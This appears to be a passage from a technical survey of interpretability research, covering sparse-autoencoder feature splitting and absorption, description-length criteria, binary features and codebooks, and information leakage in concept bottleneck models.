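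Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. They calculate its description length as 13,993 bits. This appears to be a mistake, because 13,993 is 7 times 1,999, and their formula adds those two numbers. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, so the ordinary SAE still has the shorter description length, but by a much smaller margin.

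The larger problem is that the formula leaves out the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the dictionary's size is fixed, whereas the number of bits needed for the strengths grows with the amount of data and eventually far exceeds it. But a dictionary that memorises the data grows with the data. If each of 300 million activations has its own entry, the formula gives only 7 + 28 = 35 bits per activation, far below 1,405, but storing each entry takes another 5,376 bits. The ordinary SAE's dictionary adds less than half a bit per activation. Description length therefore rules out memorisation only if it includes the dictionary.

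The dictionary also matters for colours and shapes. The figure of 3.17 bits assumes that the receiver knows every input has exactly one colour and one shape. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead encode each feature separately. If a feature is active on a share p of inputs, reporting whether it is on takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This wastes bits on the parts, because it ignores the fact that a red object can't be blue. The six parts cost 5.51 bits per input and the nine compounds 4.53. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the compounds save about 1.4 bits per input, but in a 768-dimensional space their dictionary takes up about 53 million more bits. The parts are cheaper for the first 37 million inputs or so, and the compounds after that. An answer that depends on how much text we count is hardly a fact about the network.

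Separate encoding works better when features can occur together. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with two properties, A and B. Suppose each occurs in 10 per cent of inputs. Encoding them as two features takes 0.938 bits per input. Using three features, for A alone, B alone and both together, takes more if A and B are independent (0.954 bits), but less if they occur together in 5 per cent of inputs (0.859 bits). The three-feature encoding is sparser in both cases, so sparsity alone would always select it. Minimising description length gives the more sensible rule that a combination should have its own feature only if it is common enough. The threshold here is about 2.5 per cent of inputs, two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

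Description length can also justify keeping a general feature next to a narrow one. A message that encodes "bird" only when "animal" is present is always shorter than one with separate features for birds and other animals. But the saving can be tiny. When a tenth of inputs mention animals and half of those mention birds, the message averages 0.569 bits per input instead of 0.573.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. In wide dictionaries with few active features, many features looked like whole digits from the training data. In narrow dictionaries with many active features, the features looked like small fragments of digits. The dictionary that gave the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.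 It is encouraging that a person might choose the same units, but most of what a language model represents isn't built from parts in the way digits are built from strokes.

### Explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) places description length in a wider account of what makes an explanation good. It draws on several philosophies of science to list *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One of them, simplicity, comes in three kinds. *Parsimony* is the number of entities, *conciseness* is the number of bits, and *complexity* is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation.

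These measures can give different results for the colours and shapes. Parsimony favours the compounds if the entities are the features active on an input, but the parts if they are the entries in the dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that it isn't always clear what counts as an entity. Complexity hardly distinguishes the two dictionaries, because a very short program can produce all 10,000 compounds by adding every colour to every shape.

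Other virtues matter more for deciding when to stop dividing. An explanation is *fruitful* if it predicts data that nobody had when it was proposed. It is *hard to vary* if any small change worsens its balance of accuracy and complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find SAEs only moderately hard to vary. Researchers often enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without a clear reason, and some active features affect the model's output so little that their strengths could take almost any value.

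They also write that switching from sparsity to description length solved three problems for SAEs: unwanted splitting, the choice of size and the lack of a unique answer. The published evidence, which consists of small worked examples and the handwritten digits, is weaker than that claim. The preferred dictionary still depends on how the message is encoded and whether the dictionary's own description length is included.

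All of these virtues assume that the network has a structure people can understand. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption as a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. For neural networks, the conjecture is that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. The strong version covers everything important to a network's behaviour, and the weak version covers most of it. The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on alien concepts that no explanation could convey to a person.

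Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the conjecture is important to the field, but they give no argument that it is true. The general version applies to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define. The conjecture could be true without there being one right list of features, since people can understand colours and shapes equally well as six parts or nine compounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that each network has one ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. But they think the best explanation for a person depends on her purpose and the precision she needs, much as Carnap's explications do.

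### Choosing a size for the task

Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. When they used single features to classify texts, for example by language or sentiment, the best dictionary size varied across datasets. When they tested removing one concept without disturbing others, larger dictionaries tended to do worse, though not with every increase in size.

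A medium-sized dictionary sometimes works best. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of networks that outline structures in medical images, compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the activations. The smallest had broad features that were hard to interpret. In the largest, many features were fragments and many others never activated. The middle size gave the best balance of accurate reconstruction and readable features.

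The advice works only when there is a measure of success, such as accuracy for a classifier. Someone who wants to know what a model represents has no such measure, and Leask and colleagues say their methods can't determine which size she should use.

### From memorised cases to computational primitives

Lawrence Chan, a former interpretability researcher, argues that different levels of detail can be legitimate. He places what researchers call features on a spectrum. Memorised cases, with one unit for each input, are at one end. Case analysis, which groups inputs that the network treats alike, is in the middle. Computational primitives, the quantities that the network's algorithm works with, are at the other end.

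Suppose a network answers questions about 900 pictures of coloured shapes by working out the colour and the shape separately. We could describe it using 900 memorised pictures, nine compounds (each a colour paired with a shape) or six primitives (three colours and three shapes). All three descriptions can be correct for these pictures. Chan suspects that as an SAE gets wider, its features might change from primitives to compounds and then to individual pictures. If so, a larger dictionary would describe the network's algorithm less faithfully, even though its reconstruction improved.

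Computational primitives are hard to identify even in very small networks. Chan and colleagues studied one that adds numbers as a clock does, starting again from zero after reaching a limit. After checking every possible input, they concluded that one of its layers multiplies sines and cosines. Chan later suggested that the layer approximates (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4, whose difference is the product xy. Later work found that it approximates a trigonometric integral. Chan knows of no computational primitives that researchers have established with certainty outside such toy networks.

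Case analysis is useful for testing, and it doesn't require knowing how a network recognises a concept such as blue. Software testers often divide possible inputs into classes that a program should treat alike, then try a few from each. Suppose 900 pictures fall into nine groups by colour and shape. If the network's activations are similar within each group, such as blue squares, and clearly different between groups, a tester can check a few pictures from each group instead of all 900.

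The risk comes from inputs that none of the cases cover. Suppose the pictures used to train the network and the SAE included no blue triangles, and the SAE learned the other eight compounds. If the network works with colour and shape separately, it may well handle a blue triangle correctly, as a dictionary of parts would predict. The dictionary of compounds has no feature for a blue triangle. The direction for a blue triangle equals blue square plus red triangle minus red square, but a ReLU SAE can't subtract. The auditor would see a large reconstruction error on an input that the network handles correctly.

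A concept can also be divided too finely. A network might have learned eight separate cases, without treating colour in a general way. Describing it with the six parts would then imply an ability it doesn't have, and the compounds would be the better description. Training the network without one combination and then testing it on that combination helps to tell these possibilities apart, as does intervening on its activations. If the change that makes the network treat a blue square as red also makes it treat a blue circle as red, it probably represents colour separately from shape. Unlike a count of bits, both tests depend on what the network does.

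Chan once argued that case analysis would be useless for interpretability because it may generalise differently from the network. He now thinks it is often good enough, provided researchers say which kind of feature they mean. For some knowledge, memorised cases may even be the right level of description. No rule connects celebrities with their dates of birth, so a network that knows these dates has probably memorised them one by one.

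## First letters: a sharp category that features miss

A word either starts with S or it doesn't. Nobody disputes the boundary, as they do with "vehicle" or "tall", and anyone who can read can check it. If sharp features suit any concept, they should suit this one. In *A is for Absorption* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs on first letters and found that features which seem to stand for a letter do not activate on some of the words that start with it.

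### A feature for each letter

The researchers worked mainly with Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for every layer of that model. They used SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Each prompt gave examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and ended with an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which Gemma usually completes correctly. They recorded the activation on the word in question, here "dog", and trained a logistic-regression probe for each letter on 80 per cent of the words, keeping the rest for testing.

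For each letter, they then chose the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. One or two candidates usually stood out. They measured each feature's precision (the share of its activations that fall on words starting with the letter) and recall (the share of those words that activate it), the two components of F1.

No SAE matched the probes. The letter features tended to have high precision and low recall when few features were active per token, and gained recall but lost precision when many were active. The best balance between the two was at about 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though it also varied by letter.

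### The word "short"

In one SAE for layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. If all of its activations were correct, that score would mean it misses about a third of these words. For example, it doesn't activate on "short", but feature 1085 does. Feature 1085 responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", so its obvious label is the word itself.

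But feature 1085 also encodes that the word starts with S. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly. It therefore adds about as much of the S direction as feature 6510 normally would.

To check whether Gemma uses this content, Chanin and colleagues switched off one feature at a time and measured how far the model's score for the letter S fell relative to the average for the other letters. Switching off feature 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6 points, while switching off any other feature lowered it by less than 0.5. After they removed the S component from feature 1085's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

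This is called *feature absorption*. When a specific feature activates, it also represents the content of a general feature, and the general feature doesn't activate. Absorption is more misleading than ordinary feature splitting, such as when "starts with L" split in another SAE into one feature for capital L and one for lowercase l, both easy to recognise. After absorption, the general feature still looks like "starts with S", but it fails to activate on some S words, and these exceptions aren't in its label.

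### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues count a word as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, none of the letter's main features activate, and a single other feature accounts for the model's answer. That feature must point at least slightly in the probe's direction and affect the answer clearly more than any other feature does. The *absorption rate* is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

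"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including some trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Allowing more active features reduces absorption, but the letter features then activate on more words that start with other letters.

The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it doesn't count cases where several features share the absorbed content or where the general feature is still weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, by which point the model has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, includes a version that covers these cases and works at every layer.

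Absorption is a matter of degree, so counting cases requires a threshold. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which extends the test from letters to families of concepts, reports both an average amount of absorption and a count of "full" cases. A case is full if the main features are inactive and one other feature supplies at least 40 per cent of the content that the probe detects.

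### Why the general feature falls silent

The sparsity penalty causes this because it is lower for a merged feature, as it is for base64 digits. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. Representing that activation takes a total strength of 2 with two separate features and about 1.41 with a merged one.

If the SAE uses the merged feature, the general feature must stay off on "short", or the reconstruction would contain "starts with S" twice. The encoder can do this by computing "starts with S" minus "short". On "sand", this gives 1 − 0 = 1, so the general feature is active. On "short", it gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the general feature is off. Because "short" always starts with S, the merged feature never adds "starts with S" to the reconstruction of a word that doesn't.

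Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption can also grow gradually in training. Let δ be the share of the S content that the specific feature has taken over. On the word "short", the general feature has strength 1 − δ and the specific feature has strength 1, with direction "short" + δ × "starts with S". The reconstruction is

(1 − δ) × "starts with S" + "short" + δ × "starts with S"

which equals the original activation for every δ. The total strength is 2 − δ, so each increase in δ lowers the penalty and costs nothing in accuracy. This version lets the merged direction grow longer than 1. With its length fixed at 1, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls at every step, from 2 to 1.41.

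Absorption also occurs in top-k SAEs, which have no penalty on activation strength. Only k features can be active at once, so turning off the general one makes room for another feature that can improve the reconstruction.

### When absorption disappears

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a toy model with four concepts whose directions were perpendicular. The general concept was present in 25 per cent of inputs and each of the others in 5 per cent. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. Merging would have worked poorly there, because the specific concept usually appeared without the general one. When one specific concept occurred only together with the general one, the SAE merged those two and kept the other two separate.

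The forum post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports the strengths in several variants of this experiment:

| How the two concepts occur | Input | General feature | Specific feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific only with general | General alone | 0.99 | 0 |
| Specific only with general | Both | 0 | 1.42 |
| Same, but the general concept's strength varies | Both, general at 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
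| Same, but the general concept's strength varies | Both, general at 0.75 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Specific alone 5% of the time, weak penalty | Both | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| Specific alone 5% of the time, penalty four times as strong | Both | 0 | 1.40 |

The third and fourth rows show *partial absorption*. The merged feature contains the two concepts in a fixed ratio, so it can't follow changes in one of them alone. The general feature makes up the difference when the general concept is strong and switches off when that concept is weak. The last two rows show that a strong enough penalty produces absorption even when the specific concept doesn't always imply the general one.

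The problem disappears when concepts are independent, but few concepts in language are. Dogs are animals and three is a number, so when the specific concept is present, the general one usually is too.

In the toy model, absorption also disappeared when the encoder and decoder had to use the same directions. The general feature can stay off for "short" only because its encoder subtracts that concept while its decoder doesn't. If both used the same direction, the SAE would rebuild "sand" with some "short" subtracted. This fix also worked when ten concepts shared nine dimensions, though the reconstruction was no longer perfect. The post did not test the fix on a real language model, and a commenter warns that SAEs with shared directions are much less sparse on real problems.

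### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy keeps the directions separate and changes the training objective. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. In the main experiment, an SAE for Gemma-2-2B reconstructed each activation five times, with its first 2,048 features, its first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Training minimised the sum of the five errors.

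This increases the error when a general feature is inactive on a word it applies to. Suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" is not. If "starts with S" is active on the word "short", the smallest dictionary leaves out only the content specific to that word, and the squared error is 1. If "starts with S" is inactive, the smallest dictionary leaves out both parts, and the squared error is 2.

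With an average of 40 active features, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same size. It also needed an average of one feature per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But it explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations rather than 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

The benefit extends beyond spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature didn't activate on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had a feature for "Lily" and also a general feature for female names without such gaps.

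However, because the inner dictionaries are small, they are prone to a less visible fault called hedging, which merges concepts that often occur together. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single feature on a general concept that came with a specific one a fifth of the time. The feature's direction contained about a quarter as much of the specific concept as of the general one. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so the researchers tried to make the two errors cancel out by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in training. Each level counted about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. This improved several scores and kept absorption low, but it eliminated neither fault, and no single weighting is right for every feature. The researchers suspect that hedging and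 absorption help explain why SAEs do worse than simple probes at detecting concepts in other researchers' tests.

Some of the evidence for that improvement is weak. It relies partly on targeted probe perturbation, a measure that Chanin (2026) advises against in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, partly because its scores can fall as an SAE trains. He did not audit the absorption measure, so his criticism does not affect the drop from 0.49 to 0.05. *HiPACE* (2026) adds a theoretical caution. In its simplified model, the average input contains the specific concepts as well as the general one, so showing that the smallest dictionary learns only the general concept requires a further assumption.

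Other designs that organise features into hierarchies can also reduce absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports results close to those of Matryoshka SAEs, and both do better than top-k SAEs.

### A detector with unannounced exceptions

Feature 6510 has a sharp boundary, since it is either on or off for every word. But that boundary doesn't match the one between words that start with S and words that don't, even though this category is sharp in English and the probe can detect it in Gemma's activations. The exceptions come from how the SAE divides up the content of those activations.

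This is a serious fault in a detector because the usual checks don't reveal it. The inputs on which feature 6510 is strongest all start with S, so the label looks right. High precision means only that there are few false alarms. The reconstruction error stays low too, because the SAE can rebuild "short" accurately with the other feature. Finding the gap requires testing the feature on words that should activate it. A word list is enough for letters, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a model might deceive its users. The affected letters also vary widely between SAEs, so an auditor can't learn the exceptions from one SAE and apply them to another.

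Intervening on these features also gives uneven results. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma names by switching off the feature for the true letter and switching on the feature for another. This often worked with the best SAEs, but the averages hid large differences between words, because the edit worked completely on some and had no effect on others.

The general feature's decoder direction may still be usable. In the toy model it points exactly at the general concept, so its dot product with the activation for "short" is 1 even though the feature doesn't activate. In a real network, dot products with the decoder direction would also include interference from other concepts. A commenter on the toy-model post proposes comparing the inputs that score highest on a feature's encoder direction with those that score highest on its decoder direction, since a mismatch would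 suggest absorption.

A supervised probe avoids absorption because its training objective doesn't reward it. "Short" is labelled as a word that starts with S, so missing it increases the probe's loss. No other feature can compensate for the miss, and the objective doesn't reward the probe for staying inactive. However, somebody has to choose the concept and label the examples. A researcher with enough labelled examples to test an SAE feature's recall could use them to train a probe instead, so the feature is most useful for concepts that nobody has thought to label. A probe can still miss cases if its training examples are too narrow. One trained only on lowercase words might not recognise "SHORT".

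## Features and concepts forced to be on or off

When a feature like "starts with S" is on, its strength can take any positive value. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) removed this variation by allowing each feature only two strengths, 0 and 1. The experiment directly tests whether sharper features are easier to understand.

### Why weak activations are hard to read

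Many features fit their labels only when they are strongly active. Researchers sorted the activations of one feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, into ten groups from weakest to strongest. In the top seven groups, the feature is active inside docstrings, the explanatory notes in Python code. In the lowest groups, it is also active in many passages unrelated to code.

Someone who labels this feature from its strongest examples won't notice the rest. The exact strength may also carry information that no label mentions. For example, the reconstruction may depend on whether the strength is 0.3 or 0.4, which a reader can't tell from knowing only that "the docstring feature is on". Quirke and colleagues wanted to prevent features from carrying such hidden information.

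### Setting every strength to 0 or 1

Their method adds one step to a top-k SAE. After the SAE has kept the k largest strengths, it changes each positive one to 1. With k = 2, for example, strengths of 3.1, 0.4 and 0.2 become 1, 1 and 0. (Ayonrinde and colleagues had also rounded strengths, but to many levels and only to count bits.)

This step makes training difficult because training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss, and a small change in a strength almost never moves the output from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore computed the output with the step function and the adjustments with the slope of a sigmoid. They also tried a variant that divides the features into k groups and turns on the strongest in each. This variant uses Gumbel-softmax, a method for training models to choose between discrete options.

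Most of the experiments used *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of a block of neurons from its input. These transcoders also had an extra linear path from input to output, which improves accuracy. The researchers trained binary and continuous versions on SmolLM2-135M, usually with 10 billion tokens and three random seeds each, and ran one comparison on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B.

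To score a feature, Llama 3.1 wrote a label based on 40 passages in which the feature was active to varying degrees. It then used the label to distinguish 50 other passages with the feature from 50 random passages without it. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall. In a second version of the test, Llama predicted whether the feature was active on a highlighted token.

### Readable features and very common ones

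The binary transcoders for the small model scored at least as well as the continuous ones on the highlighted-token test, at every layer and every k. But they reconstructed less of the activations' variance, and inserting them into the model made its predictions worse.

A few binary features were also extremely common. In layer 9 of the small model, one was active on more than half of all tokens, in passages with no recognisable theme. No continuous feature was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

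A few low-scoring features barely change a plain average, even if they are active often. Suppose 99 features are each active on 0.1 per cent of tokens and score 0.9, while one is active on 50 per cent and scores 0.4. The plain average is 0.90, but weighting each feature by how often it is active lowers it to 0.48. The plain average describes a feature picked at random from the dictionary, while the weighted average describes an activation picked at random from the text. Someone reading the active features on a given passage needs the weighted average.

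With this weighting, the continuous transcoders for the small model came out slightly ahead overall. The larger model gave the opposite result, with weighted scores of 0.80 for binary features and 0.66 for continuous ones on the highlighted-token test, but this came from a single training run. The researchers scored only 100 features per layer, so a weighted average could depend heavily on whether the sample included one of the very common features.

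Another test came from SAEBench. It trains classifiers to recognise concepts from only a few features, and higher scores are better:

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary, in groups | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

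In Quirke and colleagues' figures, the binary version did worse on this test only at layer 0, both before and after fine-tuning, although they write that it did worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. The grouped variant matched the continuous transcoder even at layer 0, so binary strengths don't necessarily cause a poor result there.

A perfect label score doesn't guarantee that a binary feature matches its concept. One feature with perfect scores was labeled as responding to the verb "search" and its variants, but it wasn't active on "Search" in a book title in one of its own example passages. The test didn't detect this mismatch because its negative examples were random passages, few of which would contain the word. Feature absorption causes similar mismatches. Binary strengths make a feature's boundary easier to state, but they don't make that boundary match the label.

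An auditor also cannot safely ignore features with poor labels. The researchers sorted binary features by their label scores into groups with equal total activity and switched off one group at a time. This had about the same effect on the model's predictions for every group except two with very high scores.

### Where the ambiguity goes

Quirke and colleagues suspect that binary training only moves ambiguity, so that information a continuous feature would store in weak activations ends up in the very common binary features. They suggest that having several meanings may be "an ineliminable feature of neural activations", though they say they can't prove it. If so, a complete decomposition into interpretable features would be impossible. They connect this to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that the mind is not built from logical atoms.

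That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, because very common features could have a more ordinary cause. Suppose a network tracks some quantity on every token, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 along one direction. A single binary feature approximates this quantity best by turning on at ⅓ and contributing ⅔, which leaves 1/9 of the average squared value unexplained. Three binary features that turn on at successive points and contribute 2/7 each would leave only 1/49 unexplained. They would be active on 86, 57 and 29 per cent of tokens. Each has one definite meaning, that the quantity is above a certain value, but a reader would be unlikely to guess it from short excerpts.

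Researchers could check for this by running both kinds of transcoder on the same text. If the common binary features are steps on a scale, some of them should point in similar directions, and which of them are active should predict how strongly a continuous feature activates. If they mix unrelated content from weak activations, different common features should predict the weak activations of many unrelated continuous features.

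Another test is to prevent very common features and see what gets worse. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty that does roughly this. For a binary feature active on a share p of a batch, the penalty is proportional to −p log₂ p, which is 0.5 when p is a half and 0.07 when p is 1 per cent. A second penalty discourages features from varying together. The paper reports that this method produced no very common features, and more interpretable features than the other methods tested.

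This is evidence against the displacement hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because the ambiguity could have moved into the reconstruction error instead. A fair test would compare binary dictionaries with and without the penalty on the same model, at the same reconstruction error. If interpretability still improved, the very common features would be a side effect of how Quirke and colleagues trained their transcoders.

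### Training the network to use discrete codes

Earlier, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) changed the network itself. In *Codebook Features*, they inserted a *codebook*, a learned list of directions called codes, at each layer of a trained language model. At each step, the codebook replaces the activation with the sum of the k codes closest to it in direction, so each code is either in the sum or not. They then fine-tuned the whole network to work under this restriction, which they imposed partly out of concern that weak activations can "smuggle" information past a reader.

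They tested the method on sequences from an artificial system with 100 states. Some codes identified individual states with an average precision of 97 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the best single neurons. Swapping the codes for one state with those for another made the network predict what would follow the second state. The right units in this test were discrete, which is the most favourable case for the method.

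The loss in accuracy was larger on ordinary text. A model with 410 million parameters predicted 50.5 per cent of tokens correctly on Wikipedia articles. With codebooks in its attention heads and eight codes active in each, it predicted 46.7 per cent, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Allowing 64 active codes raised this to 48.4 per cent.

In exchange, the modified network computes with the codes themselves, so its later layers can't use anything the codebook removed. Binary sparse coding leaves the original network's graded activations in place and approximates them with binary features.

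### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* starts from named concepts, whereas researchers have to work out what each code in a codebook means. Its first part predicts a list of concepts from the input, and its second part predicts the answer from those concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues set out the standard version in 2020. A common test uses 11,788 photographs of birds, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as black wings, and the model predicts which of 200 species a bird belongs to.

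Concept-based models are appealing because a person can check and correct their concepts. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak. If someone changes the size concept from medium to large and leaves the other concepts alone, the model may answer "raven" instead of "crow".

The predicted concepts can be hard or soft. A hard concept value is 0 or 1, usually obtained by rounding a probability at 0.5. A soft value is the probability itself. Training also matters. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels and never sees the first part's predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together to minimise

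λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the answer)

A small λ lets the first part sacrifice accuracy on the concepts if this improves the answer.

### How a score can leak the answer

A soft score can contain information about the answer beyond the concept it is named after. Researchers call this *leakage*. In a small example adapted from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), there are two concepts, and the right answer is yes if at least one is present. All four combinations of present and absent are equally common.

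| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Right answer | Hard value for concept 1 | Soft score for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | No | 0 | 0.1 |
| Absent | Present | Yes | 0 | 0.4 |
| Present | Absent | Yes | 1 | 0.9 |
| Present | Present | Yes | 1 | 0.9 |

Rounding the soft score at 0.5 always gives the correct value for concept 1. But the score also separates the first two rows, which differ only in concept 2. The second part of the model can therefore always answer correctly by outputting yes whenever this score exceeds 0.25, without taking concept 2 as an input.

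The problem appears when someone intervenes. In the second row, an expert confirms that concept 1 is absent and changes its score from 0.4 to 0. The model's answer changes from yes to no, although the expert entered the correct value. If an expert replaced every score with the true value, accuracy would fall from 100 to 75 per cent.

The leak also increases the model's concept loss. On the second row, a score of 0.4 has a concept loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51, while 0.1 would have a loss of 0.11. If λ is large enough, this increase outweighs the benefit of leaking. When Parisini and colleagues trained models on a task of this kind with λ at 0.01, the scores for the first concept followed the right answer more closely than they followed the concept. With λ at 1, the scores still varied with the answer, but less.

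Leakage could be dangerous in a real application. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a tissue sample, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. If the model encodes clues about spread in its aggressiveness score, a doctor who corrects that score may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to aggressiveness.

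*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces the discovery of leakage to two studies from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which parts of an image influenced each concept prediction, and found that a model can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the parts that show it. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that soft values let the second part of a model use information about other concepts or about the answer. One response was to use hard values, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an "ad-hoc" restriction on information. Rounding leaves at most one bit per concept and discards the remaining detail, whether or not it was useful.

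### Measuring leakage

Accuracy on the concepts can't reveal leakage, as the table shows. Parisini and colleagues therefore compare how much information the predicted and true concepts carry about the answer. For concept i, their *concepts-task leakage* is

(I(predicted concept i; answer) − I(true concept i; answer)) / H(answer)

or zero if this is negative. H is the entropy of the answer in bits, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. In the example above, the answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true value of concept 1 provides 0.31 of them and the soft score provides all 0.81, so the leakage is 0.50/0.81, or 0.62. A second measure, *interconcept leakage*, asks whether predicted concepts carry more information about each other than the true ones do.

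In one pair of models trained on images of coloured shapes, both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, one model kept its accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. The leakage measures distinguished the two models without this intervention. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the accuracy lost in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the measure helps predict the loss but does not replace the intervention.

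Raising λ reduced leakage, but some always remained in soft models. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the second part of the model was too simple for the task. A model that lacks a legitimate way to compute the answer tends to put the missing information into the concept scores.

Other researchers proposed their own measures at about the same time. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, and measures how much better the second predicts the answer. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, also use classifiers to estimate the extra information, and find that how stable the result is depends on the classifier. They tested their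 measure mainly on artificial data.

A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the two measures by Parisini and colleagues for four designs, with one training run each. Concepts-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and only 0.002 for a design called ECBM. But ECBM's score is low partly because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts wouldn't improve its predictions.

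### A vector for each concept

*Concept embedding models* move in the opposite direction from hard values. For each concept, the model computes two vectors from the input, one for the concept being present and one for its being absent. It also predicts a probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

p × (vector for present) + (1 − p) × (vector for absent)

If p is 0.1 but an expert knows the concept is present, she sets p to 1, and the model uses only the first vector. During training, the model receives random corrections like this so it learns to respond to them.

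A vector can hold much more than one concept. Parisini and colleagues note that these models keep essentially the same accuracy on the bird photographs when up to 90 per cent of the annotated concepts are missing in training, so the vectors must contain a great deal that the remaining concepts don't cover. When the researchers strengthened concept supervision, the probabilities carried less unintended information, but the vectors carried more information about other concepts. This is a clearer case of displacement than the one Quirke and colleagues suspect, because Parisini and colleagues measured the information in both the probabilities and the vectors.

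Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on concept embedding models, argues that some leakage is worth having. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model limited to an incomplete list can't be accurate. He calls leakage *benign* if it supplies the missing information and stays separate from the part of the representation that an intervention changes. To encourage this, he adds a training term that measures the error on the answer when all the concepts are set to their true values.

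His main example uses only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. A model without leakage named the species correctly in 47.6 per cent of photographs. A model with 500 additional unlabelled activations reached 73.3 per cent and predicted the 22 concepts almost as well. It also responded better to corrections, so intervention doesn't require removing all leakage.

Having too few concepts explains only part of the 26-point gap. Parisini and colleagues trained a classifier on the true values of the same 22 attributes, and it reached about 84 per cent. Much of the poor result therefore comes from errors in recognising the concepts, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different classifiers.

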